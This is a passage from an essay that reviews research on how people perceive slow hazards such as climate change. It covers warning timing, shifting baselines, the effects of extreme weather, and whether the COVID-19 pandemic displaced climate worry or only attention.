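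Separating experience of harm from experience of safety resolves part of this conflict. In the flood example, the resident's estimate was 5 after reading the statistic, 0.5 after ten quiet years and 20.4 after a flood. A statistic can therefore be less frightening than a recent disaster but more frightening than a long run of good luck. Weber's claim about the power of experience concerns disasters, while the card decks mostly show the effect of good luck, so both can be true.

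But this way of reconciling them implies that statistics should make people with quiet lives more worried than they would otherwise be. If those people stay calm, their own uneventful experience must outweigh the figures they have read. The card-deck experiments cannot show that it does, because each participant received either the odds or the experience and never had to weigh one against the other.

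The experimenters also recorded choices without asking about fear, and a student can prefer a sure $9 to a gamble without being afraid. Weber suggests that rare outcomes gain weight in these experiments through attention, because people look at a small slice of a pie chart for about as long as a large one. People in a laboratory have little else to look at, but outside it they can ignore a small probability entirely, as many do when they turn down subsidized flood insurance.

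Weber guesses that the difference depends on how a hazard feels, so people exaggerate a small chance of something they dread and ignore other small chances. This would reconcile her two claims, since she says warming inspires little dread. The only evidence she offers is Rottenstreich and Hsee's 2001 paper on kisses and electric shocks, part of which later failed to replicate.

According to prospect theory, people who read odds give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Many gradual harms are moderate in size and close to certain, so statistics about them should produce too little concern, as Weber claims, and experience should produce more.

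Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, ran a similar test with imaginary carbon taxes. People could pay $6 immediately or risk a later tax of $18 or $36. The later tax had a 20 or 80 percent chance of being charged, in 10 or 60 years. Forty-three participants read these details, and 44 learned them by sampling two unlabeled buttons.

Both groups took the risk more often when the probability was low. Probability made a larger difference among people who had sampled, which fits the idea that experience makes people more responsive to a likely harm. But only the people who read the details took more risks when the tax was smaller or further away. Dutt and Gonzalez represented each year of delay by one second, so a wait of 60 years lasted a minute, and the delay results provide little evidence about how people respond to real delays.

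### When people have both the odds and the experience

People who live with a slow hazard usually have some statistics and a lot of uneventful experience. To find out which matters more, researchers have to provide both. In *Feedback Produces Divergence From Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice*, Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer (2008) told people the exact odds of a series of gambles and let some of them see the result after each choice. Those who saw results gave small probabilities less weight than those who did not. The feedback changed their choices even though they already knew the odds.

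Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez similarly found in 2011 that people given both a description and feedback chose much as people with feedback alone did. People offered a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to prefer the sure loss at first, but most prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

These results are better evidence than the original card decks for Weber's claim that experience outweighs description. They also support the revised argument that a run of safe outcomes cancels the effect of a statistic. But people in these experiments knew the odds from the start, whereas the warning about a slow hazard usually arrives after years of safe experience.

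Barron and colleagues studied this order of events. Their participants chose a hundred times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press had a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $15. Half the participants read a warning about the $15 loss before they started. The rest read it after 50 choices and were told the danger had been there from the beginning.

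The last 50 choices are the ones to compare, because by then both groups had read the warning. In the second of the five studies, every participant saw what both buttons paid on every round, so the two groups had the same information by the halfway point. After that, people who had been warned early chose the risky button 53 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those warned late.

Fifty safe rounds are almost no evidence against a 1-in-1,000 risk, since about 95 percent of people would get through them unharmed even if they pressed the risky button every time. Anyone who believed the warning had no reason to consider those rounds. Some people in the late group may have trusted the experimenters less for having left out something important, but both groups read the same statement of the odds.

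The third study most closely modeled a delayed harm. Any $15 loss took effect only at the end of the session, so nobody saw one while choosing. This also fixed a weakness of the first two studies, in which Barron and colleagues had to drop the few participants who saw the loss. As in those studies, people chose the risky button less often after an early warning (46 percent of the time) than after a late one (71 percent).

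The risky button paid 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one, so choosing it was reasonable. To learn what fully informed people would prefer, Barron and colleagues described both buttons to another 50 participants and asked them to plan a hundred rounds in advance. Of those who had to choose one button for all hundred rounds, 28 percent chose the risky one. Those who could divide the rounds gave it an average of 24 percent. The early-warning groups were closer to these informed preferences than the late-warning groups, but they still chose the risky button about twice as often as people who had only read a description. Even people who knew the danger from the start seem to have become more willing to take the risk as the 13-cent payments came in.

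Records of drug use show a similar pattern. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest warning for cisapride, a stomach medicine. According to figures that Barron and colleagues cite, use then fell by 17 percent among first-time patients and rose by 2 percent among repeat patients. The repeat patients had taken the drug safely, but they also knew whether it helped them, which is a good reason to respond differently. The laboratory studies are more convincing because researchers chose at random who got the early warning.

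Warnings about gradual hazards nearly always come late in this sense, because researchers can measure the harm only after many people have been exposed for years. Smokers had smoked for decades without noticing any harm before epidemiologists could show the danger. Someone warned about AI chatbots after using one every day without noticing any harm would also be in the late-warning group.

Barron and colleagues estimated that 70 to 90 percent of the difference between the groups arose because the warning had more influence when people read it first. The rest came from habit, as people kept pressing the same button. Their fourth study suggests that a warning has this extra influence only if people are making decisions when they get it. Participants spent the first 50 rounds only watching what the two buttons paid, then began choosing for money. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant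 difference. People who had read it before watching chose the risky button 77 percent of the time, almost as often as people in the second study who had read it late.

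## Unusual weather and how the sense of normal follows slow change

The odds in the card and button experiments never changed, so people who sampled for long enough could learn them. A gradual hazard is harder to learn from, because conditions shift while people are still getting used to them. A warm winter is some evidence of a warming climate, but it also changes what people expect of the next winter. If expectations keep up with the change, people can live through it without any one year surprising them.

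### How quickly people stop remarking on the weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people's sense of normal weather follows slow change. They collected 2.18 billion location-tagged Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. They classified a post as being about the weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 posts by hand.

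Moore and colleagues had less than three years of posts, too short a record to show people getting used to a new climate, so they compared places with different histories. For each county and week of the year, they took the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a baseline and calculated how far the same week had departed from it in each of the previous 15 years. A mild week in March might be new to one county but routine in another that had already had several mild Marches. Their model accounted for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, and the usual seasons in each state.

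People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect faded with repeated exposure. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the reference point led to more posts where such cold was new, but not where people had already had more than five years of it. People's expectations depended most on the weather between two and eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

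Comments about hot, humid weather faded even faster, though the sample was smaller and the estimates less precise. When Moore and colleagues added hot places with dry air, the initial effect shrank and the uncertainty grew. They therefore used cold weather for their estimate of memory, an odd basis for conclusions about warming but a cautious one, since people adjusted more slowly to cold.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, perhaps by buying warmer coats, and no longer minded. They scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two programs that classify language as positive or negative. Posts were more negative in unusually cold weeks when the weather was cold, and in unusually hot weeks when it was hot and humid. This was still true after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on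 the temperature. They call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal frog that stays in a pot of slowly heating water.

Scoring words is a crude way to measure mood, and people may worry about heat without posting about it. Still, the results are decent evidence that people can stop remarking on weather that still makes them miserable. Moore and colleagues also report, as an initial result, that belief in climate change was more common in counties where recent temperatures were high relative to the past few years, even after controlling for longer-term warming.

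### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

A moving baseline is a sense of what is normal that follows recent conditions. Moore and colleagues write it as a weighted average of past temperatures. If C(y) is the temperature in year y, the temperature that seems normal that year is

N(y) = w₂C(y − 2) + w₃C(y − 3) + … + w₈C(y − 8)

where the weights w add up to 1. The departure people feel is the difference between C(y) and N(y).

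Suppose the temperature rises steadily by b degrees a year. The temperature k years ago was then lower than today's by b times k, so

N(y) = C(y) − b(2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈)

The sum in brackets is the average age of the memories that make up the baseline. Call it T. Then

felt departure = C(y) − N(y) = bT

The result does not depend on the total amount of warming. If all seven years had equal weight, T would be exactly five years. The more recent years count for more, so T is probably a little lower.

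With warming of 0.03°C a year and a lag of five years, the felt departure is 0.15°C. It takes some time to reach that level after warming begins. The recency-weighted rule from the flood example, with a again set at 0.2, also has an average lag of five years, and it gives these figures:

| Years since warming began | Total warming | Felt departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03°C | 0.03°C |
| 5 | 0.15°C | 0.10°C |
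| 10 | 0.30°C | 0.13°C |
| 20 | 0.60°C | 0.15°C |
| 50 | 1.50°C | 0.15°C |

After 50 years the climate has warmed by 1.5°C, but people feel only 0.15°C of that, and ordinary variation makes even this hard to notice. Suppose a region's yearly average varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. By then, only about one year in 740 would be cooler than the original average, but nearly four in ten would seem cooler than normal against the moving baseline. Moore and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this calculation, using 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Warming is faster in that scenario, but an average of 26 percent of years would still seem cooler than expected.

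The formula also implies that people feel the speed of a change rather than its size. If the rate of warming doubled, the felt departure would eventually double. If warming stopped, the felt departure would disappear within eight years, although all 1.5°C of warming would remain. The same arithmetic would apply to a doctor whose skill declined a little each year, if the doctor judged that skill only against recent work.

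People don't always judge by recent experience, though. In 2010 Weber retold the story of English settlers who expected Newfoundland to have a moderate climate because it lies south of London. They kept that belief through repeated cold, crop failures and deaths, and invented increasingly complicated explanations for the weather. People's sense of normal is more likely to shift with experience when they have no theory or written record to compare the present with.

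### One trend shown as temperatures and as a frozen lake

If people miss slow change because no single year stands out, the same trend should seem more serious when it appears as a sudden break. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with graphs in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told more than 700 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Randomly chosen participants saw the town's average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, while the rest saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two data sets with matching correlations so that neither showed a stronger trend.

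Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a SciCommBites summary of the research, reports an average of 7.5 among those who saw the lake record and 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. In a second experiment, which used records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the main experiments, the standardized difference was 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time.

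To find out why, Liu and colleagues asked about 400 more people whether they could see a point where the pattern changed. In the lake group, 73 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent in the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. Both trends were gradual, so the researchers call the sudden shift an illusion. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher than those who didn't.

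The lake graph shows a more abrupt change than the temperature graph, and its subject is also easier to picture and care about, because a lake that no longer freezes means no skating. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort may also contribute.

The experiment also doesn't reproduce the moving baseline, because everyone saw 80 years of data at once and didn't have to remember any of it. With that record in front of them, even people who saw the gradual temperature data rated the impact well above the middle of the scale. Abruptness made a moderate difference to how serious the change seemed. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether it would make anyone worry or act.

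Their idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which had not frozen over for several years. Grace Liu, then a student, talked to long-term residents and searched local newspapers, and found that people felt the decline of skating as a loss. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people may remember a lost activity much longer than they remember a run of temperatures.

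### Whether bad weather has taught people to worry

In the title of her 2006 paper, Weber wrote that global warming does not scare us "(yet)", which fits her forecast that people would learn to fear it by living through the damage. The forecast can come true only if these people become more worried and their worry lasts or builds up.

Polls taken at a single time seem to support the first part. In EPIC's *2025 Poll Americans Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change* (2025), from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, people who had experienced extreme weather were more likely to want the federal government to fight climate change. But these polls rely on people's own accounts of the weather they experienced, and worried people may notice and remember more bad weather.

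Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, compared 1,451 Americans' reports of extreme weather with official storm records. Among Democrats, 43 percent lived in a county with a recorded extreme event in the previous 30 days, compared with 48 percent of Republicans. Yet when asked about the previous 120 days, Democrats reported more extreme weather than Republicans did. The two measures cover different periods and types of event, but the mismatch suggests that political outlook affects what people count as extreme. Similarly, Weber had earlier found that Illinois farmers who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend over the previous seven growing seasons, while those who believed it was constant remembered none. The two groups' memories were about equally inaccurate.

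A better test measures exposure with weather records and relies on repeated interviews with the same people. Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, did this with a large British survey conducted throughout the year. Some respondents happened to be interviewed within 30 days after extreme heat in their neighborhood, so Sansone could compare those answers with the ones they gave at other times. After extreme heat, an index of climate beliefs rose by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 3 percent of its average. The effect was larger when the heat lasted at least three days, and it faded within two to three months. Less extreme heat made no measurable difference.

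Sansone then followed people from 2012–14 to 2018–20 to see whether repeated heat had a lasting effect. After adjustment for personal circumstances and local conditions, those who had been through the most hot spells gained about 2 points less on a 100-point version of the index than people who had been through none. This is the opposite of what Weber predicted. The effect was strongest among homeowners and people who were already concerned, so Sansone suggests that people with the most at stake play down the threat to protect themselves from anxiety. A moving baseline could explain why people who had been through more heat ended up no more worried than others, but not why their concern grew less.

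Before adjustment, climate concern in Britain rose by 5.4 points over the six years among people whose neighborhoods had no hot spells, and by 5.3 points among people whose neighborhoods had the most. The negative effect therefore depends on the adjustments, and Sansone warns that political changes such as the Brexit referendum may have affected hotter areas differently. With or without the adjustments, there is no sign that heat made people worry more.

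British hot spells are a mild form of personal evidence. In the period Sansone studied, they lasted little more than a day on average. Hurricanes are closer to the "potentially devastating consequences" Weber was writing about, and the evidence on them is mixed. *In the Eye of the Storm* (Arias and Blair, 2024) reports on a survey that was already under way when Hurricane Ian struck in autumn 2022. Exposure to the storm increased belief in human-caused climate change and support for action among both Democrats and Republicans, but the effects faded within six months.

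For *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), researchers at the University of Gothenburg surveyed 1,155 Americans a month before the hurricane, which killed more than 250 people in 2024, and asked them the same questions again immediately afterward. Views on climate change, concern about extreme weather and voting intentions stayed the same, even among people in the areas the hurricane hit. The election was five weeks away, and the researchers suggest that coverage focused on how politicians handled the disaster rather than on its link to the climate.

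How researchers define extreme weather may explain some of the disagreement. Quoß and Rudolph (2026), in *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, counted at least 280 plausible definitions in published work. They applied 34 of them to almost 3,000 Swiss residents interviewed in early 2018 and again in late 2019, after two record-breaking summers. With 31 of the definitions, exposure had no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy. With two it appeared to increase support, and with one it appeared to reduce it. If exposure had no effect, chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 34, so three is weak evidence of an effect.

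Quoß and Rudolph also found that people who had experienced more extreme weather, according to weather records, did not perceive the weather as more extreme than others did. This fits a moving baseline, in which people in hotter places come to expect more heat. But everyone in Switzerland heard about the record summers, and Quoß and Rudolph point out that this may have changed opinion across the whole country, which a comparison between more and less affected residents can't detect.

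News could produce such a shared change. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* finds that some of the effect of extreme weather on Europeans' concern about climate change comes through news coverage. It combines 12 rounds of opinion surveys with coverage from 2,481 outlets in 22 countries. If news is the main route, people can become worried about floods without having been in one, and Weber's forecast could come true more through description than personal experience.

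The short-lived effects of heat and of Hurricane Ian resemble the flood example, in which alarm faded within a few years, more than Weber's forecast. Worry would stay high only if disasters came often enough to renew it. This assumes that worry depends on the harm people suffer. If it depends on surprise instead, frequent disasters would eventually seem normal and cause less worry. In the Twitter study, bad moods persisted while comments faded, but it is unclear from the posts whether worry would persist like the moods or fade like the comments.

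### Blaming the climate, and politics

Weber's forecast also depends on people blaming climate change for the damage they suffer. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*. People who believed that climate change had made their country's extreme weather worse were more supportive of climate policies, such as fuel taxes and public transportation. For five of seven kinds of extreme weather, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared when the researchers controlled for land area and national levels of belief in climate change.

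Cologna and colleagues had data on the share of each country's population exposed to a hazard, but not on whether individual respondents had experienced one. They also averaged exposure over decades, so their measure can't show how people respond when disasters become more frequent. They note that supporting climate policy may make people quicker to blame climate change for a storm, rather than the other way around.

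If people worry more after a disaster because they blame climate change for it, exposure should matter most among those who do. Cologna and colleagues found this pattern for heat waves and tropical cyclones. They found the reverse for river floods, droughts and wildfires, where exposure was linked to more support for climate policy mainly among people who did not strongly blame climate change.

Wyss and colleagues also found the reverse. Their participants repeatedly chose between a larger bonus for themselves and lower carbon emissions. The researchers carried out one of each person's choices, using emission certificates to make the effect on the climate real. The amounts stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could time how long each person looked at the carbon figures. Recent extreme weather was associated with more attention to carbon among people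 who blamed climate change least, and less among those who blamed it most. People who are already convinced may have little left to learn from another storm, or may avoid information they find threatening.

Politics had a clearer effect than the weather in this experiment. The odds of choosing lower emissions were about twice as high for Democrats as for Republicans, and recent extreme weather did not change the gap. In the Helene survey, too, differences between the parties were much larger than differences between places the hurricane hit and places it missed. But people on the right can respond to experience too. In Britain, the short-lived response to extreme heat was concentrated among people who used right-leaning media or supported more conservative parties. These people had been less concerned to begin with.

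## Argentine farmers, the COVID-19 pandemic and whether one worry pushes out another

People who worry about a slow hazard also have money, illness and crime to worry about. Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry implies that these threats compete, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". If she is right, a recession or an epidemic should make people worry less about the climate. Weber gave the example of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Americans became more concerned about terrorism and seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties.

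### Where the idea came from

Weber credited the idea to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who in 1991 had studied a different question, how people prefer to time events. They described pairs of events, such as two losses of money, and asked people whether they would rather have both on the same day or some time apart. People generally preferred to keep two serious losses apart. Linville and Fischer's explanation was that people have limited emotional resources, which they use up coping with bad events and recover over time. Someone who loses money in the morning has less left for coping with a failed exam that afternoon, but may have recovered by the following week.

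Linville and Fischer did not track how worry about one threat changed as another grew. Their explanation also concerns the capacity to cope, and a person who is short of it should find a second bad event harder to bear. Weber's hypothesis is that worry itself is limited, so a new threat should reduce worry about an old one. Linville and Fischer's resource also renews itself, and a pool of worry that did the same might run low for a few days but probably not for a year. Researchers needed separate evidence to apply their result to public opinion about the climate.

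### Fourteen farmers and a forecast

The first direct test involved grain farmers in Argentina. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, gave 14 farmers descriptions and maps of two pieces of land and asked them to choose a crop for each of 12 plots. The farmers chose crops again after receiving a forecast of a very dry spring, typical of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific that affects weather elsewhere. Both times, they rated their worry about four risks from 0 to 10.

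| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

Worry about politics fell slightly after the forecast, although the forecast had nothing to do with politics. Hansen and colleagues took this as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. They also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it.

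Total worry rose by 2.4 points, but it should have stayed the same if the pool of worry had a fixed size and was already full. The drop in worry about politics offset only about a sixth of the increase in the other three worries. If the pool still had room, there was no reason for worry about politics to fall. Worry about input prices rose the most, although the researchers had changed nothing about prices between the two rounds. Weber's 2006 account of the experiment omits both this increase and the number of farmers.

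Fourteen farmers are too few to support firm conclusions. The drop in worry about politics was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. In a sample this small, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.81 to +0.04, so there could be a strong trade-off or none. The second correlation adds little because it comes from the same farmers rating the same risks again.

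The findings might also be explained without a limited supply of worry. The experiment had no control group of farmers who made the choices twice without a forecast, and everyone answered in the same order, so worry about politics might have dropped simply because the farmers had already done the exercise once. People who rate four risks side by side may also treat the scale as a ranking, and mark politics down to show that the weather now comes first. The correlations could reflect real differences in risk, since a farmer with flood-prone land and no debts has good reason to worry more about rain than about taxes.

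### Recessions and the pandemic

Larger events seemed to support the hypothesis. Ekinci and van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, cite polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2009, a period that included the financial crisis. They add that politicians' changing messages may also explain the drop. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review similar findings from Britain during the same recession and from Japan after the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011.

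The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test. It arrived suddenly and frightened people in many countries, but gave them no obvious reason to think the climate had become safer. Several research teams had surveyed people before it started and could question them again.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, ratings of the danger to respondents and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that humans are changing the climate became slightly stronger. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent of respondents chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.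 For the UK's future, the two were almost level.

People can judge a problem serious without feeling much about it, so these answers might have stayed the same even if worry had fallen. Evensen and colleagues recommend that future studies measure feeling more directly. They also considered whether other events had kept concern from falling, since the 14 months between the surveys included school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires. Respondents who had heard about these events changed their views of how serious climate change is no more than other respondents did.

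*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) reports a Norwegian survey in which 7,998 people answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus had reached Norway, and again a year later. Their worry fell slightly. Among all respondents, including those who took part in only one year, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

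This drop is consistent with a finite pool of worry. But if fear of the virus had pushed out worry about the climate, the people most afraid of the virus should have shown the biggest drop. Gregersen and colleagues asked 2,065 of the participants how much they worried about catching the virus or about a relative catching it, and neither answer was related to the change in their climate worry. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant drop, although they were about as worried about the virus as most older people.

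Anxious people tend to worry more about everything, which can hide a trade-off when researchers compare different people at a single moment. Someone whose climate worry drops from 5 to 4 still worries more than a calmer person whose worry drops from 3 to 2. Comparing changes in worry avoids this common problem. Few Norwegians can have worried much about infection before January 2020, so their worry a year later is a reasonable measure of how much it had grown. The test is limited because Norway had relatively few cases, most participants were not very afraid of catching the virus, and the questions did not cover lost jobs or loneliness.

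Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, ran a broader test in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), which followed opinion in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. They wrote that nobody had yet produced conclusive evidence for the hypothesis. As people became more worried about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. A large American survey, which questioned people repeatedly, gave the same result.

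*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) analyzed two large European surveys and, according to Błaszczyk and Dyczek, found that climate worry even grew in several countries.

### Attention fell much more than worry

Sisco and colleagues call the alternative the finite pool of attention, the hypothesis that threats compete for people's attention rather than for their worry. Evidence for it is easier to find. Evensen and colleagues counted tweets as well as running surveys. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145 percent of tweets with a UK location contained the word "climate". Over the next six months, the share fell by more than half, to 0.064 percent. Every monthly share after the pandemic began was below the lowest one before it.

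Part of any such drop occurs because tweets about a new subject increase the total, which lowers the climate share even if people tweet about climate as often as before. But only about 1.5 percent of the later tweets contained the word "covid". Adding that many tweets, with no other change, would have lowered the climate share only from 0.145 to about 0.143 percent. A limit on attention is not the only possible explanation for the rest of the drop. For example, lockdowns kept climate protesters at home, which probably left people with less climate news to discuss.

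Smirnov and Hsieh compared tweets about climate change with COVID-19 cases and deaths from 2019 to 2021. On days with more cases and deaths, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that worry had shifted from climate change to the pandemic.

The change in emotion is some of the best pandemic evidence for the original hypothesis, but it could have another cause. If the most frightened people switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would have been calmer on average even if nobody had become less worried. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from day to day and ask about their worries.

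In a more recent test, *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied air pollution in Nanjing, China. Smog is also a slow hazard, but people can see it and feel it in their throats, unlike climate change. The researchers interviewed 508 residents in 2018 and 2019 and surveyed another 500 online in 2022. The later group saw air pollution as less dangerous and was more willing to accept it at every pollution level the researchers asked about.

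The air had become cleaner, and people had more trust in the government's ability to control pollution, but neither change explained the drop in perceived risk. Liu and colleagues think the virus probably displaced concern about smog. They asked about feelings as well as judgments, including whether people saw smog as an ordinary risk or a frightening one.

This is the clearest survey result in favor of a finite pool of worry, but it comes from a weaker design than the British and Norwegian panels. The two groups were different people, who answered in different ways, and anything else that changed over the three years is counted as an effect of COVID-19. Smog may also have seemed milder by comparison with a deadly virus, which would lower people's ratings without using up any capacity to worry. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show which explanation is right.

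They also counted posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Nanjing users wrote about 400 to 700 posts on air pollution per quarter in 2019, and the number gradually fell over the next two years as posts about COVID-19 took over. The table separates these measures of attention from those of worry and related judgments.

| Study | Who or what the researchers followed | Worry, or judged seriousness | Attention |
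|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | The same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020; UK tweets | Three of four ratings unchanged; one fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale | "Climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 percent of tweets |
| Gregersen and colleagues | The same 7,998 Norwegians in January 2020 and January 2021 | Small fall, unrelated to worry about infection | – |
| Sisco and colleagues | Surveys, tweets and news in the United States, Italy and China | No fall as worry about COVID-19 grew | Fell as attention to COVID-19 grew |
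| Smirnov and Hsieh | Climate tweets, 2019 to 2021 | Less fear and anger in tweets when cases and deaths were high | Fewer tweets when cases and deaths were high |
| Stefkovics and colleagues | Two large European surveys | Rose in several countries | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 508 Nanjing residents in 2018–19 and 500 others in 2022; Weibo posts | Perceived risk of air pollution fell | Posts on air pollution gradually declined in 2020 and 2021 |

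The Norwegian averages fell by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while British tweets about the climate fell by more than half. These figures are not directly comparable, because the units differ and people can stop tweeting about a subject more easily than they can stop worrying about it. But the surveys that followed the same people found that the virus displaced little or no existing worry.

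Liu and colleagues also used the World Risk Poll, in which people in more than 100 countries name the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The share who named pollution fell from 0.62 percent in 2019 to 0.38 percent in 2021, while the share who named a health risk rose from 14.7 to 19.6 percent. Each person could give only one answer, and the 2021 survey added COVID-19 to the options. Someone who switched from pollution to COVID-19 might have been as worried about pollution as before. The poll therefore measures salience, and its format means that a larger share for one threat leaves a smaller share for the others combined.

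### Whether worry spreads instead

A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, is that worry about one threat makes people more worried about others. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested it in 1983 by having people read a short, newspaper-style account of a death. Readers then gave higher estimates of how often people die from many causes, including ones unrelated to the story. A cheerful story lowered the estimates. The explanation is that people consult their mood when they judge a danger, even if something else caused it.

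This would explain why the Argentine farmers became more worried about input prices after a forecast of dry weather, though they may also have had practical reasons to worry. It would also explain why worries about COVID-19 and climate change tended to rise together, as Sisco and colleagues found. Some people see the two threats as connected, but that did not fully explain the pattern.

Ekinci and van Lange tested the two hypotheses in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 402 British adults read about either the dangers of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Reading about COVID-19 should have made people less willing to act on climate change if worry is finite, and more willing if worry spreads. It made them more anxious but had no measurable effect on their environmental behavior or intentions. The result was the same in the second experiment, which measured willingness to help refugees.

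The first experiment had enough participants for about an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so the result is evidence against a large effect in either direction. But Ekinci and van Lange measured general anxiety and action, not worry about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, distinguishes worry from anxiety. The participants were also more than a year into the pandemic, and they can't have learned much from a single article.

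In exploratory analyses, participants who felt closer to the pandemic were sometimes more willing to act on the other crises. This suggests that concern about one crisis may spread to others, but some people may simply take all such problems more personally.

War is a harsher test of whether one worry pushes out another than a magazine-style article. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, about 19 months after Russia invaded. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, and just over half gave the maximum score of 10. Of those most affected, 56 percent were highly worried about climate-related bad weather in the next three years, compared with 44 percent of those who gave a score of 5 or less. If the war had used up people's capacity for worry, the most affected should have been the least worried about the climate. After adjusting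 for age, gender and place of residence, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the most affected group.

This is strong evidence against a simple finite pool, but weaker evidence that war makes people worry about the climate. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's worry changed. People who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of another, and anxious people may rate both the war and the weather as worse. Błaszczyk and Dyczek add that respondents may not have separated climate change from the war's environmental damage.

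A new threat could take attention away from an old one while also making people more fearful in general. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, surveys would show little overall change in worry. The Norwegian result fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that neither effect is large.

### What competition for attention does to a slow hazard

When researchers measure worry and attention separately, most of the evidence for the original claim turns out to be about attention. Weber's practical advice still holds fairly well, because she wanted scientists and policymakers to think about the whole set of risks they hoped to keep in "the public's awareness", and awareness is closer to attention than to worry. The complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the present harms of AI reflects a similar fear of distraction.

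In the experimental study *Credible Threat* (2020), Bostrom and colleagues asked American internet users about the coronavirus and climate change. According to Gregersen and colleagues, people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on at the time. Bostrom and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of a finite pool of worry, but a limit on attention would explain the results equally well.

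According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek's summary, Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read one focused on the climate. Because both groups read a message, mentioning another crisis may have reduced support, or the climate-focused message may have raised it. In an experiment in Germany, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

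A slow hazard is at a disadvantage in this competition. During an epidemic, officials publish new case numbers every day, but journalists have little to report on any given day about a hazard that grows gradually. People might therefore go months without thinking about a danger that would still worry them if an interviewer mentioned it. This would help explain why the public can call global warming serious yet rank it near the bottom of its concerns, and why people who say they are very worried sometimes feel little urgency.

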